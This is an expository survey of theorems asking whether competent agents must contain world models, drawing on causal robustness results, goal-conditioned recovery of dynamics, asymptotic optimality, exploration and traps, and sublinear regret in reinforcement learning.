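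With more variables, the proof starts with the direct causes of utility and works back through their causes until it has covered everything upstream. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition with the same induction. To control utility despite disturbances, an agent must account for how utility depends on its direct causes, then how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

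Regret makes the switching point less precise. If the robot may lose up to 0.05 units, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the experimenter may estimate anything from 0.76 to 0.84 instead of 0.8. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, they identified the correct direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

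The ban on decisions that affect the environment excludes most of what people ordinarily call agents. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove this restriction, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their proof covers cases such as an industrial robot that moves around a plant and transforms the products it handles.

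### What "adapting" means in the causal theorem

Richens and Everitt say that an agent capable of adapting to enough shifts must have learned a causal model. They define adaptation as achieving low regret in the changed environment, either by applying earlier knowledge or by retraining there. They focus mainly on the first case, in which the agent knows what has changed and must respond correctly without further practice. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients, so must reason from how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases affect symptoms.

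They argue that telling the agent which shift has occurred loses no generality. Responding to a known shift is easier than responding to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. An agent that does well without being told the shift would still satisfy the premise if it were told, because it could ignore that information.

The argument is valid, but an agent that doesn't receive the label usually cannot satisfy the premise from its first decision, because no door at the junction is right in every domain. Such an agent has to collect observations after the shift, so the recovered information may have come from those observations. In the proofs, a *policy oracle* assigns to each σ the policy the agent ends up using. Richens and Everitt deliberately leave open how the agent arrives at that policy, so that the result also covers agents that receive new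 data in each domain.

The robot that tries the left door and then keeps to the door with the battery always settles on the correct door if we put it in each domain and wait. The map from domains to final policies is perfect, but the robot started with no information about either domain and got it from the environment. Richens and Everitt's analysis of transfer learning is consistent with this, since it requires the causal model to be identifiable from the original training data *together with* the data from all the new domains. The agent must already contain the model only when it responds on the basis of the label alone.

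The number of labels also matters. The sign-reader at the junction responds correctly to two labels, and its behaviour reveals only which door goes with which sign. The theorem requires good responses to infinitely many interventions, covering every environment variable and every mixture of those interventions. Its premise is therefore much more demanding than "some fixed policy performs well", even though it requires no learning in use. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full network.

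### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is a fully observed Markov decision process without a reward, with finitely many states, at least two actions, and dynamics that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out *traps*, situations from which no later action can recover lost value.

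A basic goal specifies a set of states and actions to reach, and whether to reach it now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals combine into sequences ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩, which the agent must achieve in order, and sequences combine with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. For example, a cleaning robot's goal "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger, or do the living room first" has depth 3.

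The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history and a goal ψ and returns an action. The competence premise is that, for every goal ψ of depth at most n,

probability that π achieves ψ ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ.

Here δ is a proportional shortfall in the chance of success. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

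To recover the model, an experimenter gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the experimenter wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let b be any other action, m a number of trials and k a threshold. The agent can achieve the goal in either of two ways:

- take a as the first action, and then arrive in s′ *at most* k times in m trials of action a in state s;
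- take b as the first action, and then arrive in s′ *more than* k times in m such trials.

Each trial uses two basic goals: the agent returns to s and takes action a, and then it either arrives in s′ or doesn't. The first action adds one more, so m trials give a depth of n = 2m + 1.

After its first action, a competent agent has little left to decide, because it can always return to s for another trial and can't influence how any trial turns out. The number of arrivals X therefore follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability p of arrival in each. The best chance of success is P(X ≤ k) if the agent starts with a, and P(X > k) if it starts with b. An optimal agent takes whichever first action gives the better chance.

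The experimenter now raises k from 0 and notes k\*, the first threshold at which the agent chooses a. For an optimal agent this is the median of X, which is always within one of mp, so k\*/m is a good estimate of p. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. The theorem limits the resulting error to

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose p is 0.3, the goal involves 100 trials (so n is 201) and δ is 0.1. The bound is √(0.42/180), or about 0.048, so the estimate must lie between 0.25 and 0.35.

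In this case the agent's choices are more informative than the bound implies. At k = 29, the first branch succeeds with probability 0.462 and the second with 0.538. Choosing the first would fall short of the required 0.9 × 0.538 = 0.484, so the agent has to choose b. At k = 30, the probabilities are 0.549 and 0.451, and the agent has to choose a. It must switch at exactly 30, so the estimate is 0.30. If δ rises to 0.5, the switch may come anywhere from 28 to 32, and the error bound rises only to 0.065.

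Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the full table of dynamics. Although the premise covers all goals up to depth n, the proof uses only a small number of these either-or goals. But the model may be inaccurate about rare events. If p is 0.001 in the example above, the error may be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. An agent can satisfy the premise while treating such a transition as impossible.

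The result depends on long goals. If every goal concerns only the next state, even an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the value of any transition probability. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is optimal for every such goal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices are compatible with any values of those probabilities. Even when two actions differ, the agent needs to know only which is more likely to achieve the goal, not how likely either is to do so.

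Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the premise, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average. The results show that the procedure can recover a model without access to the agent's internals. They do not test whether a system built without a model would acquire one, because each agent planned with an explicit model that it had built from its exploration.

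Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new domains requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than generalising to new tasks. Suppose two variables, X and Y, change together at every step. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the probability of each new pair of values. These probabilities generally do not determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The agent needs to know the causal direction if the domain changes through an intervention on X, because Y will respond only if X is its cause.

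### Random choices and hidden states

The goal theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always observes the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some loss of accuracy.

A *stochastic* policy may choose a with one probability and b with another. The experimenter therefore looks for the threshold at which a becomes the likelier choice. The new error bound, for m trials, is

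√( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

This holds only if δ is below one half. An agent that picks a or b by tossing a fair coin, and then pursues the chosen branch as well as possible, always has at least half the best available chance of success. It therefore satisfies the premise at δ = 0.5 on every either-or goal, but its choices contain no information about p.

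The table compares the guaranteed errors for p = 0.3.

| Goal depth n | Trials m | δ | Deterministic agent | Stochastic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.339 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.065 | no guarantee |
| 20,001 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.046 | no guarantee |

The last row bears on a strong claim in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent with a very high failure rate must still have learned a highly accurate model if its goals are long enough. This is true of deterministic agents, which must commit to one branch, but a stochastic agent can avoid committing, and at high failure rates this method then recovers nothing. Other goals might reveal more, since the limit of one half comes from Cifuentes's use of goals with two alternatives.

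The second extension covers agents that receive only an observation, which may not identify the state. The same error bound holds, even if every state produces the same observation. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, and explains that the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first action, an agent can move at random. It will eventually reach s and take action a there as many times as the goal requires, and each trial will succeed with probability p. Moving at random is therefore optimal, and the observations are irrelevant. The agent may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has.

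The result depends heavily on how Cifuentes sets up the problem. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not always need the true dynamics. For example, in a world where everything looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the theorem, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of a world we could recover from an agent competent only at goals about its observations.

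Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each original goal combines an enormous number of sequences, one for each order in which the successes and failures might occur. Each new goal has only two alternatives, such as "arrive in s′ once, or fail to arrive four times in a row". If p is 0.3, the first has probability 0.3 and the second 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so an optimal agent prefers the first. With three failures in a row, the second has probability 0.343 and the preference reverses. These two choices show that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318, using goals no deeper than 9. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. The agent must again be deterministic, and if it is not optimal, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

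### A model in the policy and a model in use

These theorems go further than the coherence results that Wentworth set aside, because the beliefs those results assign to a chooser may be unrelated to the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that we might be able to assign a world model in this way even to a purely random policy. Their own theorem recovers the environment's actual dynamics from the policy, within a stated error, so any process that produces a policy satisfying the premise must put that information into it. They infer that no training method can produce a general agent while avoiding the difficulty of learning how its environment works.

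The system need not have a part that it consults for this information. In both theorems, an observer compares the system's responses to many inputs and calculates the model from the points where the responses change. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its theorem establishes a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and makes no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

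We can build a system that has the first kind of model without the second. For the example with p = 0.3 and 100 trials, the system uses a table with 101 rows, one for each threshold k. Rows 0 to 29 contain action b, and rows 30 to 100 contain action a. The system also has a fixed route back to s from every other state, and an instruction to take action a on arrival. It does as well as possible on all 101 goals. After the first step its behaviour is memoryless, like that of the optimal policy in the published proof. An observer can recover p from the point where the table changes from b to a, and further tables would supply the remaining transition probabilities. But only the observer uses p as a model, by extracting it and reasoning with it. The system never predicts an outcome or compares two plans, and it has no response to a goal that is not in its tables, although the tables contain the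 information needed to work one out.

Someone had to know p to write the table, so Garrabrant's wider conjecture could place the planning in the table's history. A defender of the narrower conjecture could reply that the full premise covers every goal up to depth n, and that no table could hold them all. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. With the junction's three states and two actions, there are more than 2^262,000 goals of depth 3. This is again the argument from compactness, which gives good reason to expect planning in real systems that are competent at a great many goals. Neither theorem makes the argument rigorous, because their proofs don't limit the policy's size.

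Evidence that a system uses its model has to come from inside the system, because no set of responses can show this without an intervention on the model. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data, so the predictions depended on the representation. The experiment does not show that the network planned, since its task was to predict legal moves rather than to win.

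A system may also use a model that these theorems cannot detect. An agent with an accurate model but a poor planner might fail at many goals and so violate the theorems' premise. Richens and colleagues accept that examining such an agent's activations might reveal knowledge that their procedure misses. They also describe a variant of the theorem that recovers the agent's own model of the world, whether or not it is accurate. This variant assumes that the agent has such a model and acts nearly optimally according to it.

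The theorems also do not cover the third part of agent structure, a representation of what the system values. In one case the experimenter supplies the goal as an input, and in the other the observer has to know the utility function in advance. A system that only responds to goals from outside can satisfy the goal premise without having a lasting goal of its own.

The goal premise also does not require a system to cope with an unfamiliar environment. Suppose we move the table-driven system to an environment where p is 0.7 instead of 0.3. For k = 50, it still starts with action a, so it succeeds only if there are at most 50 arrivals in 100 trials, which now has a probability below one in 10,000. It will make the same choice however often it fails, and an observer who queries it will still recover 0.3. The original theorem applied to this system, and these failures do not contradict it, because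 its premise concerned only the first environment.

The causal theorem covers many domains, but all are variations on one known network. Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that add new variables, introduce selection effects or change the utility function. An agent could respond perfectly to every intervention on the variables it has labels for and still be unable to discover a new cause, such as a third crew that nobody has described to it. Richens and colleagues say that competence at long tasks cannot be guaranteed in environments whose dynamics nobody can model in advance, so an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts.

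## Asymptotic optimality as the premise

A system in an unfamiliar environment will make mistakes while it learns how the environment works. A premise of *asymptotic optimality* allows these early mistakes. It requires only that the system's performance approach the best possible over time in every environment of some class, without the system being told which one it is in.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares them with a third, optimality in mean. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount function gives the reward r_k at step k a weight γ_k. The *value* of policy π after history h is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on:

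V_π(h) = E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h] / (γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …).

Let V_best(h) be the highest value any policy could have from the same history, and let Δ_t = V_best(h) − V_π(h) be the gap at step t.

| Version | Condition in every environment of the class | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Δ_t → 0 with probability 1 | Serious gaps eventually stop |
| In mean | E[Δ_t] → 0 | A serious gap at step t becomes ever less likely, but such gaps may recur forever |
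| Weak | (Δ_1 + … + Δ_t)/t → 0 with probability 1 | Serious gaps may recur forever, but they take up a vanishing share of the time |

The strong version implies the other two, and neither of those implies the other.

Suppose the battery is always behind the left door, and each reward counts for 10% less than the one before it (*geometric discounting* with γ = 0.9). One robot goes left except on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It is weakly optimal because its mistakes become rare, but it is not strongly optimal or optimal in mean, because the gap is at least 0.1 on each of those visits. A second robot goes right on visit t with probability 1/t. It makes about 14 mistakes in the first million visits, against 20 for the first robot, and it also never stops making them. It is still strongly optimal, because its value on visit t is an average over what it might do next, and a mistake with probability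 1/t lowers that average less and less as t grows.

The premise is harder to satisfy for larger classes of environments. If the class contains only the junction's two domains, the robot that tries a door and remembers the result is strongly optimal. A memoryless policy can be strongly optimal there only if there is a sign. The usual class in this literature contains every *computable* environment, meaning every environment a computer program could simulate. The sign-reader is not strongly optimal in that class, because some of the environments have false signs.

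### What no policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter proved three negative results for the class of deterministic computable environments. A variant of the junction illustrates the first. The left room now always holds a half-charged battery, worth 0.5. The right room starts empty, but from some visit onward it may hold a full battery, worth 1.

Suppose a deterministic policy is strongly optimal if the full battery never arrives. Each trip to the empty room reduces its value to 0.45 or less, when it could have had 0.5. This gap has to go to zero, so there must be a last trip. If the full battery arrives just after that trip, the robot cannot notice, and it keeps earning 0.5 when it could earn 1. So no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all of these environments. The published proof covers every computable discount function. Some of these give weight to an ever longer future, so one wasted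 step barely reduces the value, and the proof therefore uses long runs of exploratory steps.

The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. For any program that chooses actions, we can write an environment that runs a copy of the program and gives a reward of 1 only when the action taken differs from the copy's choice. The program gets no reward there, while another policy could get 1 at every step.

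The third result concerns farsighted agents. With the weights γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. To rule out a reward that takes this long to unlock, it would have to explore from step t to step 2t, and do so repeatedly. This exploration would take up a fixed share of its lifetime, so its average gap can't go to zero.

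### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under a prior over environments, so we might expect it to explore the right amount. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that fits the half-charged battery. The prior probability that the full battery never arrives is 1/2, and the probability that it arrives on visit i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), counting visits from 0. The discount factor is again 0.9.

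The robot should look in the right-hand room on visit 0. The battery is already there with probability 0.25, so looking once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for going left.

Now suppose the robot looks on visit 100 and finds nothing. The probability that the battery never arrives is then 102/103. Even if another look were certain to secure full reward in every remaining case, it would be worth only about 0.455. The robot therefore never looks again, and if the battery arrives on visit 1,000, it misses half of the available reward forever.

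Leike reports a general theorem by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The theorem covers AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns a probability to every computable environment and plans for the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a worse case, the "dogmatic prior", in which the agent strongly believes that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. If the policy earns some reward, the agent may never depart from it to test that belief.

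AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, even though it has an explicit world model, planner and measure of value. A theorem that took asymptotic optimality as its competence premise would therefore not apply to the field's standard example of an agent.

### Thompson sampling and Inq

Two agents do meet the criterion, and both choose partly at random. An agent using *Thompson sampling* draws one environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates its beliefs, and draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the agent follows each policy for one *effective horizon*, which is long enough to cover nearly all of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, 29 steps cover 95% of it.

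They proved that this policy is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Roughly, if the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it follows that environment's best policy, earns less than predicted, and lowers its belief in that environment. If an environment predicts too little reward, the agent lowers its belief in it after drawing a better one and earning more. (Random rewards complicate this, and the actual proof takes a different route.) At the junction, the agent still gives a probability of 1/103 to a later arrival after the failed look on visit 100. A Bayes-optimal robot ignores that chance, but a Thompson sampler acts on it in up to one draw in 103, so it will look again eventually.

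Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. If it samples a wrong environment, it may commit to several bad steps, and once it has taken the first, its value is certain to fall well below the optimum. Leike and colleagues constructed an example where this happens infinitely often.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) closed that gap with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. It also considers "expeditions" of every length m. An m-step expedition is the plan from which Inq expects to learn most in m steps, measured by how far its beliefs would move. At each step, Inq follows a given m-step expedition with a probability proportional to that expected gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Because it chooses again at every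 step, it completes a three-step expedition only if chance selects it three times in a row, so the value never drops sharply as it does in Thompson sampling.

The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn about which environment it is in. The amount it expects to learn by exploring therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the probability that it explores. By then Inq can predict the results of any course of action fairly well, so it can pick the best one. In simulated grids with a single reward dispenser, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and better on a 20 × 20 grid.

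These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different policies and discount functions.

| Result | Policies | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None is strongly optimal | Deterministic | Any computable function |
| None is weakly optimal | Computable | Any |
| None is weakly optimal | Deterministic | Horizon grows in proportion to age |
| One is weakly optimal (Lattimore and Hutter) | Explores in random bursts | Geometric |
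| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | Random | Any |
| Inq is strongly optimal | Random | Horizon stays bounded |

Randomness makes strong optimality possible. The argument about the last trip to the right-hand room does not rule out a policy that goes there with probability 1/t, because that policy never makes a last trip and the value it loses by exploring still tends to zero. A bounded horizon also matters, because an agent that looks ever further ahead may need to predict more than it has had time to learn. Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible without a bounded horizon.

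Computability is a harder obstacle. Inq is not computable over the full class, and Cohen and colleagues note that the second negative result extends to random policies. No program satisfies strong optimality for all computable environments, so we could learn nothing about the internal structure of an actual program from a theorem with that premise. This obstacle can be avoided with a smaller class. Given a source of random numbers, Lattimore and Hutter's agent can run if a program can list the environments in the class. One such class is the Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions, and rational rewards.

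### Exploration without end

To be asymptotically optimal, a system must use its history, as the junction shows, and keep exploring. Leike gives an example in which the agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon infinitely often, because a path to higher reward may open at any time and only a complete attempt would reveal it. Occasional random steps are not enough in general, since an agent that explores with probability 1/t may miss something that is visible only once every 2^t steps.

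*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* derives a much more disturbing consequence. The argument for a strongly optimal agent runs as follows.

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
2. In the true environment, the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.
3. It follows that the agent tries everything. Take any computable policy, any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, the agent will follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.
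4. Destruction stays within reach. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a computable policy, followed for k steps, would destroy the agent with probability at least ε.
5. Therefore the agent is eventually destroyed, with probability 1.

The third step needs a proof. Suppose the agent jumps off a particular ledge nine times and never again, although it keeps coming back to the ledge. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the tenth jump and then pays the maximum reward forever. It is computable, so it belongs to the class, and nothing the agent has observed can rule it out. In that environment the best policy jumps at once and has a value of nearly 1, while the agent stays on the ledge with a lower value. The gap never closes, which contradicts the first premise. (A plan with several steps takes a further argument by induction.)

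If each attempt is fatal with probability 0.01, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004.

If the fourth premise is false, destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself has lost much of its ordinary capacity. This inference seems hasty, because an agent that kept making backups of itself might also push the risk of each attempt below any fixed ε, and nobody would call it incapacitated. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The conclusion for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, namely that destruction either happens or stops being accessible for a fixed share of the time.

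Denying the second premise doesn't help much, because the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not there is a heaven to find. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which requires good performance even in environments we have little reason to believe in, such as one where the tenth jump leads to bliss. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would lead to flight, which an asymptotically optimal child would have had to test. They conclude that AIXI's policy of giving up exploration looks reasonable by comparison.

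*Exploration Unbound* (2024) uses a different standard of optimality and describes an environment in which neither an agent that stops exploring nor one that always explores is optimal. The best agent in that environment has to keep switching at random between exploring and exploiting what it knows. So although the trips off the ledge result from one definition of optimality, endless exploration does not depend on that definition alone.

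None of this requires much internal structure. Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores at random. When it isn't exploring, it uses a model, the first environment on its list that fits everything it has observed. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent can come arbitrarily close to strong optimality without a model. Its agent, AIQI, uses its history to predict how much reward each action will lead to over the next H steps. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fixed share of random actions. It never simulates the environment or compares plans. For any ε > 0, suitable settings bring the eventual gap down to ε or less.

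The proof assumes that AIQI's candidate predictors include the correct one for its own behaviour, which is a strong condition because that behaviour depends on the predictions. A defender of the agent-structure conjecture could also point out that AIQI has a narrow world model, since it forecasts reward, which is one result of an action. But given the theorem, near-optimality in the limit probably doesn't imply that an agent has a separate model and planner.

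### A million arbitrary steps

Asymptotic optimality concerns only what happens in the limit. Leike writes that any finite number of steps is irrelevant and that the agent "can be arbitrarily lazy". Suppose a system takes its first million actions from an arbitrary table and then starts a fresh copy of Inq. The environment from that point on is still computable, so Inq's guarantee applies and the combined system is strongly optimal. Conversely, a system may act perfectly for a million steps, then stop exploring and fail to satisfy the premise.

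No finite record of behaviour can therefore confirm or refute the premise. This is a serious defect if we hope to learn about a system's internal structure from its behaviour. It is less damaging to the inference itself, since the combined system does contain a learner, and a finite table alone can't satisfy the premise because it runs out of rows. But the premise doesn't specify when the learner takes over, so any system we observe might still be in its first million steps.

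Leike considers the obvious remedy, requiring a rate such as a gap below 0.05 within a stated number of steps, impossible for general environments without further assumptions, because what matters may stay hidden from the agent for any length of time.

### Optimal inside a trap

The other objection applies to Bowling and Elelimy's measure as well, because V_best(h) is the best value available *from the present history*, so a robot locked in an empty room counts as optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step is asymptotically optimal.

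If the junction had a third door leading into such a room, the rule "take the third door" would be strongly optimal in both of the junction's domains. This rule is memoryless, deterministic and computable, and an agent that follows it learns nothing and needs no model, planner or goal. In a class where every environment has such a door, asymptotic optimality therefore supports no inference to agent structure. The rule fails in the class of all computable environments, since some third doors lead somewhere useful. But there the premise has the opposite fault, because it requires the agent to enter traps to check what they contain. Leike, in wording suggested by Toby Ord, sums this up as a choice between getting caught in a trap and not being asymptotically optimal.

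### Repairs and their costs

We could exclude traps from the class by requiring, as the goal theorem does, that every state be reachable from every other. For such *communicating* processes, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm whose regret after T steps grows like K log T, where K depends on the process, and shows that no reasonable algorithm can do better. The algorithm is hard to run because K is hard to compute. The bigger problem is that the requirement is unrealistic. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms that assume every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically where some are not.

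We could instead keep the traps and compare the agent with what was possible from the start, so that entering a trap counts as a loss. Then no policy can succeed if the class of domains is too broad. Suppose one door leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door the agent chooses first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two domains. This premise requires assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes or gets some help.

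Another option is a cautious agent, such as an *infra-Bayesian* one, which leaves some possibilities without a probability and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such an agent with Bayesian ones on a choice between two arms, where the world may be safe or risky. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't rely on an estimate of how likely the risky world is. But an agent that avoids the worst case may never learn that a suspicious option was safe, so it gives up asymptotic optimality.

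Help can come from a *mentor*, who knows more about the dangers and can choose actions for the agent. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent must either keep asking forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this positive result to Markov decision processes with irreversible steps and infinitely many states. Both regret and the number of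 questions grow more slowly than time if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states.

Mentee's guarantee is only as good as its mentor, so the mentor must be trustworthy. The guarantee is also a weaker basis for inferring agent structure, because a system could match a competent mentor's performance and stop asking for help just by learning to copy the mentor, without predicting the result of any action.

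## Sublinear lifetime regret as the premise

Asymptotic optimality takes no account of what a system loses before it performs well, whereas regret counts those losses. For a policy π that runs for n steps in an environment μ, Leike and colleagues define regret as

R_n(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + r_n | π′, μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_n | π, μ].

The comparison policy π′ is the best one for μ over those n steps, and it starts from the same first step as π. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but they count equally whenever they arrive. *Lifetime* regret adds up over one run in which the environment is never reset after a mistake. It is *sublinear* if R_n/n, the average loss per step, goes to zero. The premise would require sublinear regret in every environment of some class.

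Starting the comparison from the first step makes entering a trap count as a loss, but it also means that in some classes no policy can meet the standard. One of the two unmarked doors leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and the two environments differ in which door is which. A policy that opens the left door first with probability p loses pn in one environment and (1 − p)n in the other. Leike calls a class *learnable* if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it, so this pair of environments is not learnable.

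### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the environment. As before, V_best(h) is the highest discounted value available after history h. Let π\* be the optimal policy. An environment is *recoverable* if

sup over π of | E[V_best(h_t) | π\*] − E[V_best(h_t) | π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Suppose one robot acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the optimal policy, while another follows the optimal policy from the start. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their prospects at step t shrinks to zero as t grows. The junction is recoverable under any discounting, because every visit offers the same choice whatever happened earlier.

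Whether other environments are recoverable can depend on the discount function. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 on every step it spends beside a battery, and can wander down a corridor to a point five steps away. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the robot's value at the far end is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, compared with 1 at the battery. This gap of 0.41 is the same at step 100 as at step 10,000, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the robot can always walk back. If the reward at step t is instead weighted by e^(−√t)/√t, the robot looks further ahead as time passes, so losing five steps matters less, and the gap shrinks from about 0.22 at step 100 to about 0.025 at step 10,000.

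If the horizon grows without limit, every finite, weakly communicating process is recoverable. A process is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it leaves for good whatever it does.

### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount function meets three conditions.

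| Condition on the discount weights | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every step has a positive weight | The policy doesn't care about steps with zero weight and may lose a lot on them |
| The weights never increase | The policy may make its costly mistakes on steps that happen to have low weight |
| The effective horizon grows more slowly than time | The policy may spend a fixed share of its life exploring |

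The proof compares π with the policy that collects the most reward over n steps. Because the environment is recoverable, π always has nearly as good prospects as that policy would have had. Because π is asymptotically optimal in mean, it realises nearly all of those prospects. From some step t₀ on, the other policy's lead, averaged with the discount weights, is therefore below any chosen ε. A lemma converts this into a limit on the undiscounted lead over n steps:

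total lead ≤ t₀ + ε(n − t₀ + 1) + H_n(ε)(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H_n(ε) is the number of steps after which less than a share ε of the discount weight remains. For example, let ε be 0.01, t₀ be 1,000 and n be a million, with geometric discounting at 0.9. The horizon is then 44 steps and the limit is about 11,035, or 0.011 per step. As n grows, the average loss falls to ε, and ε can be as small as we like.

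Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class if the discounting conditions hold. The robot that goes to the wrong door on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on also has sublinear regret, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean. Sublinear regret is therefore the weaker requirement in recoverable environments with suitable discounting.

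Without recoverability, even a policy that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward can have linear regret. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 1 per step for ten steps followed by nothing, and a reward of 0.5 per step forever. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight, so the policy takes the first option and then gets 0.5 less on every later step than it would have with the second.

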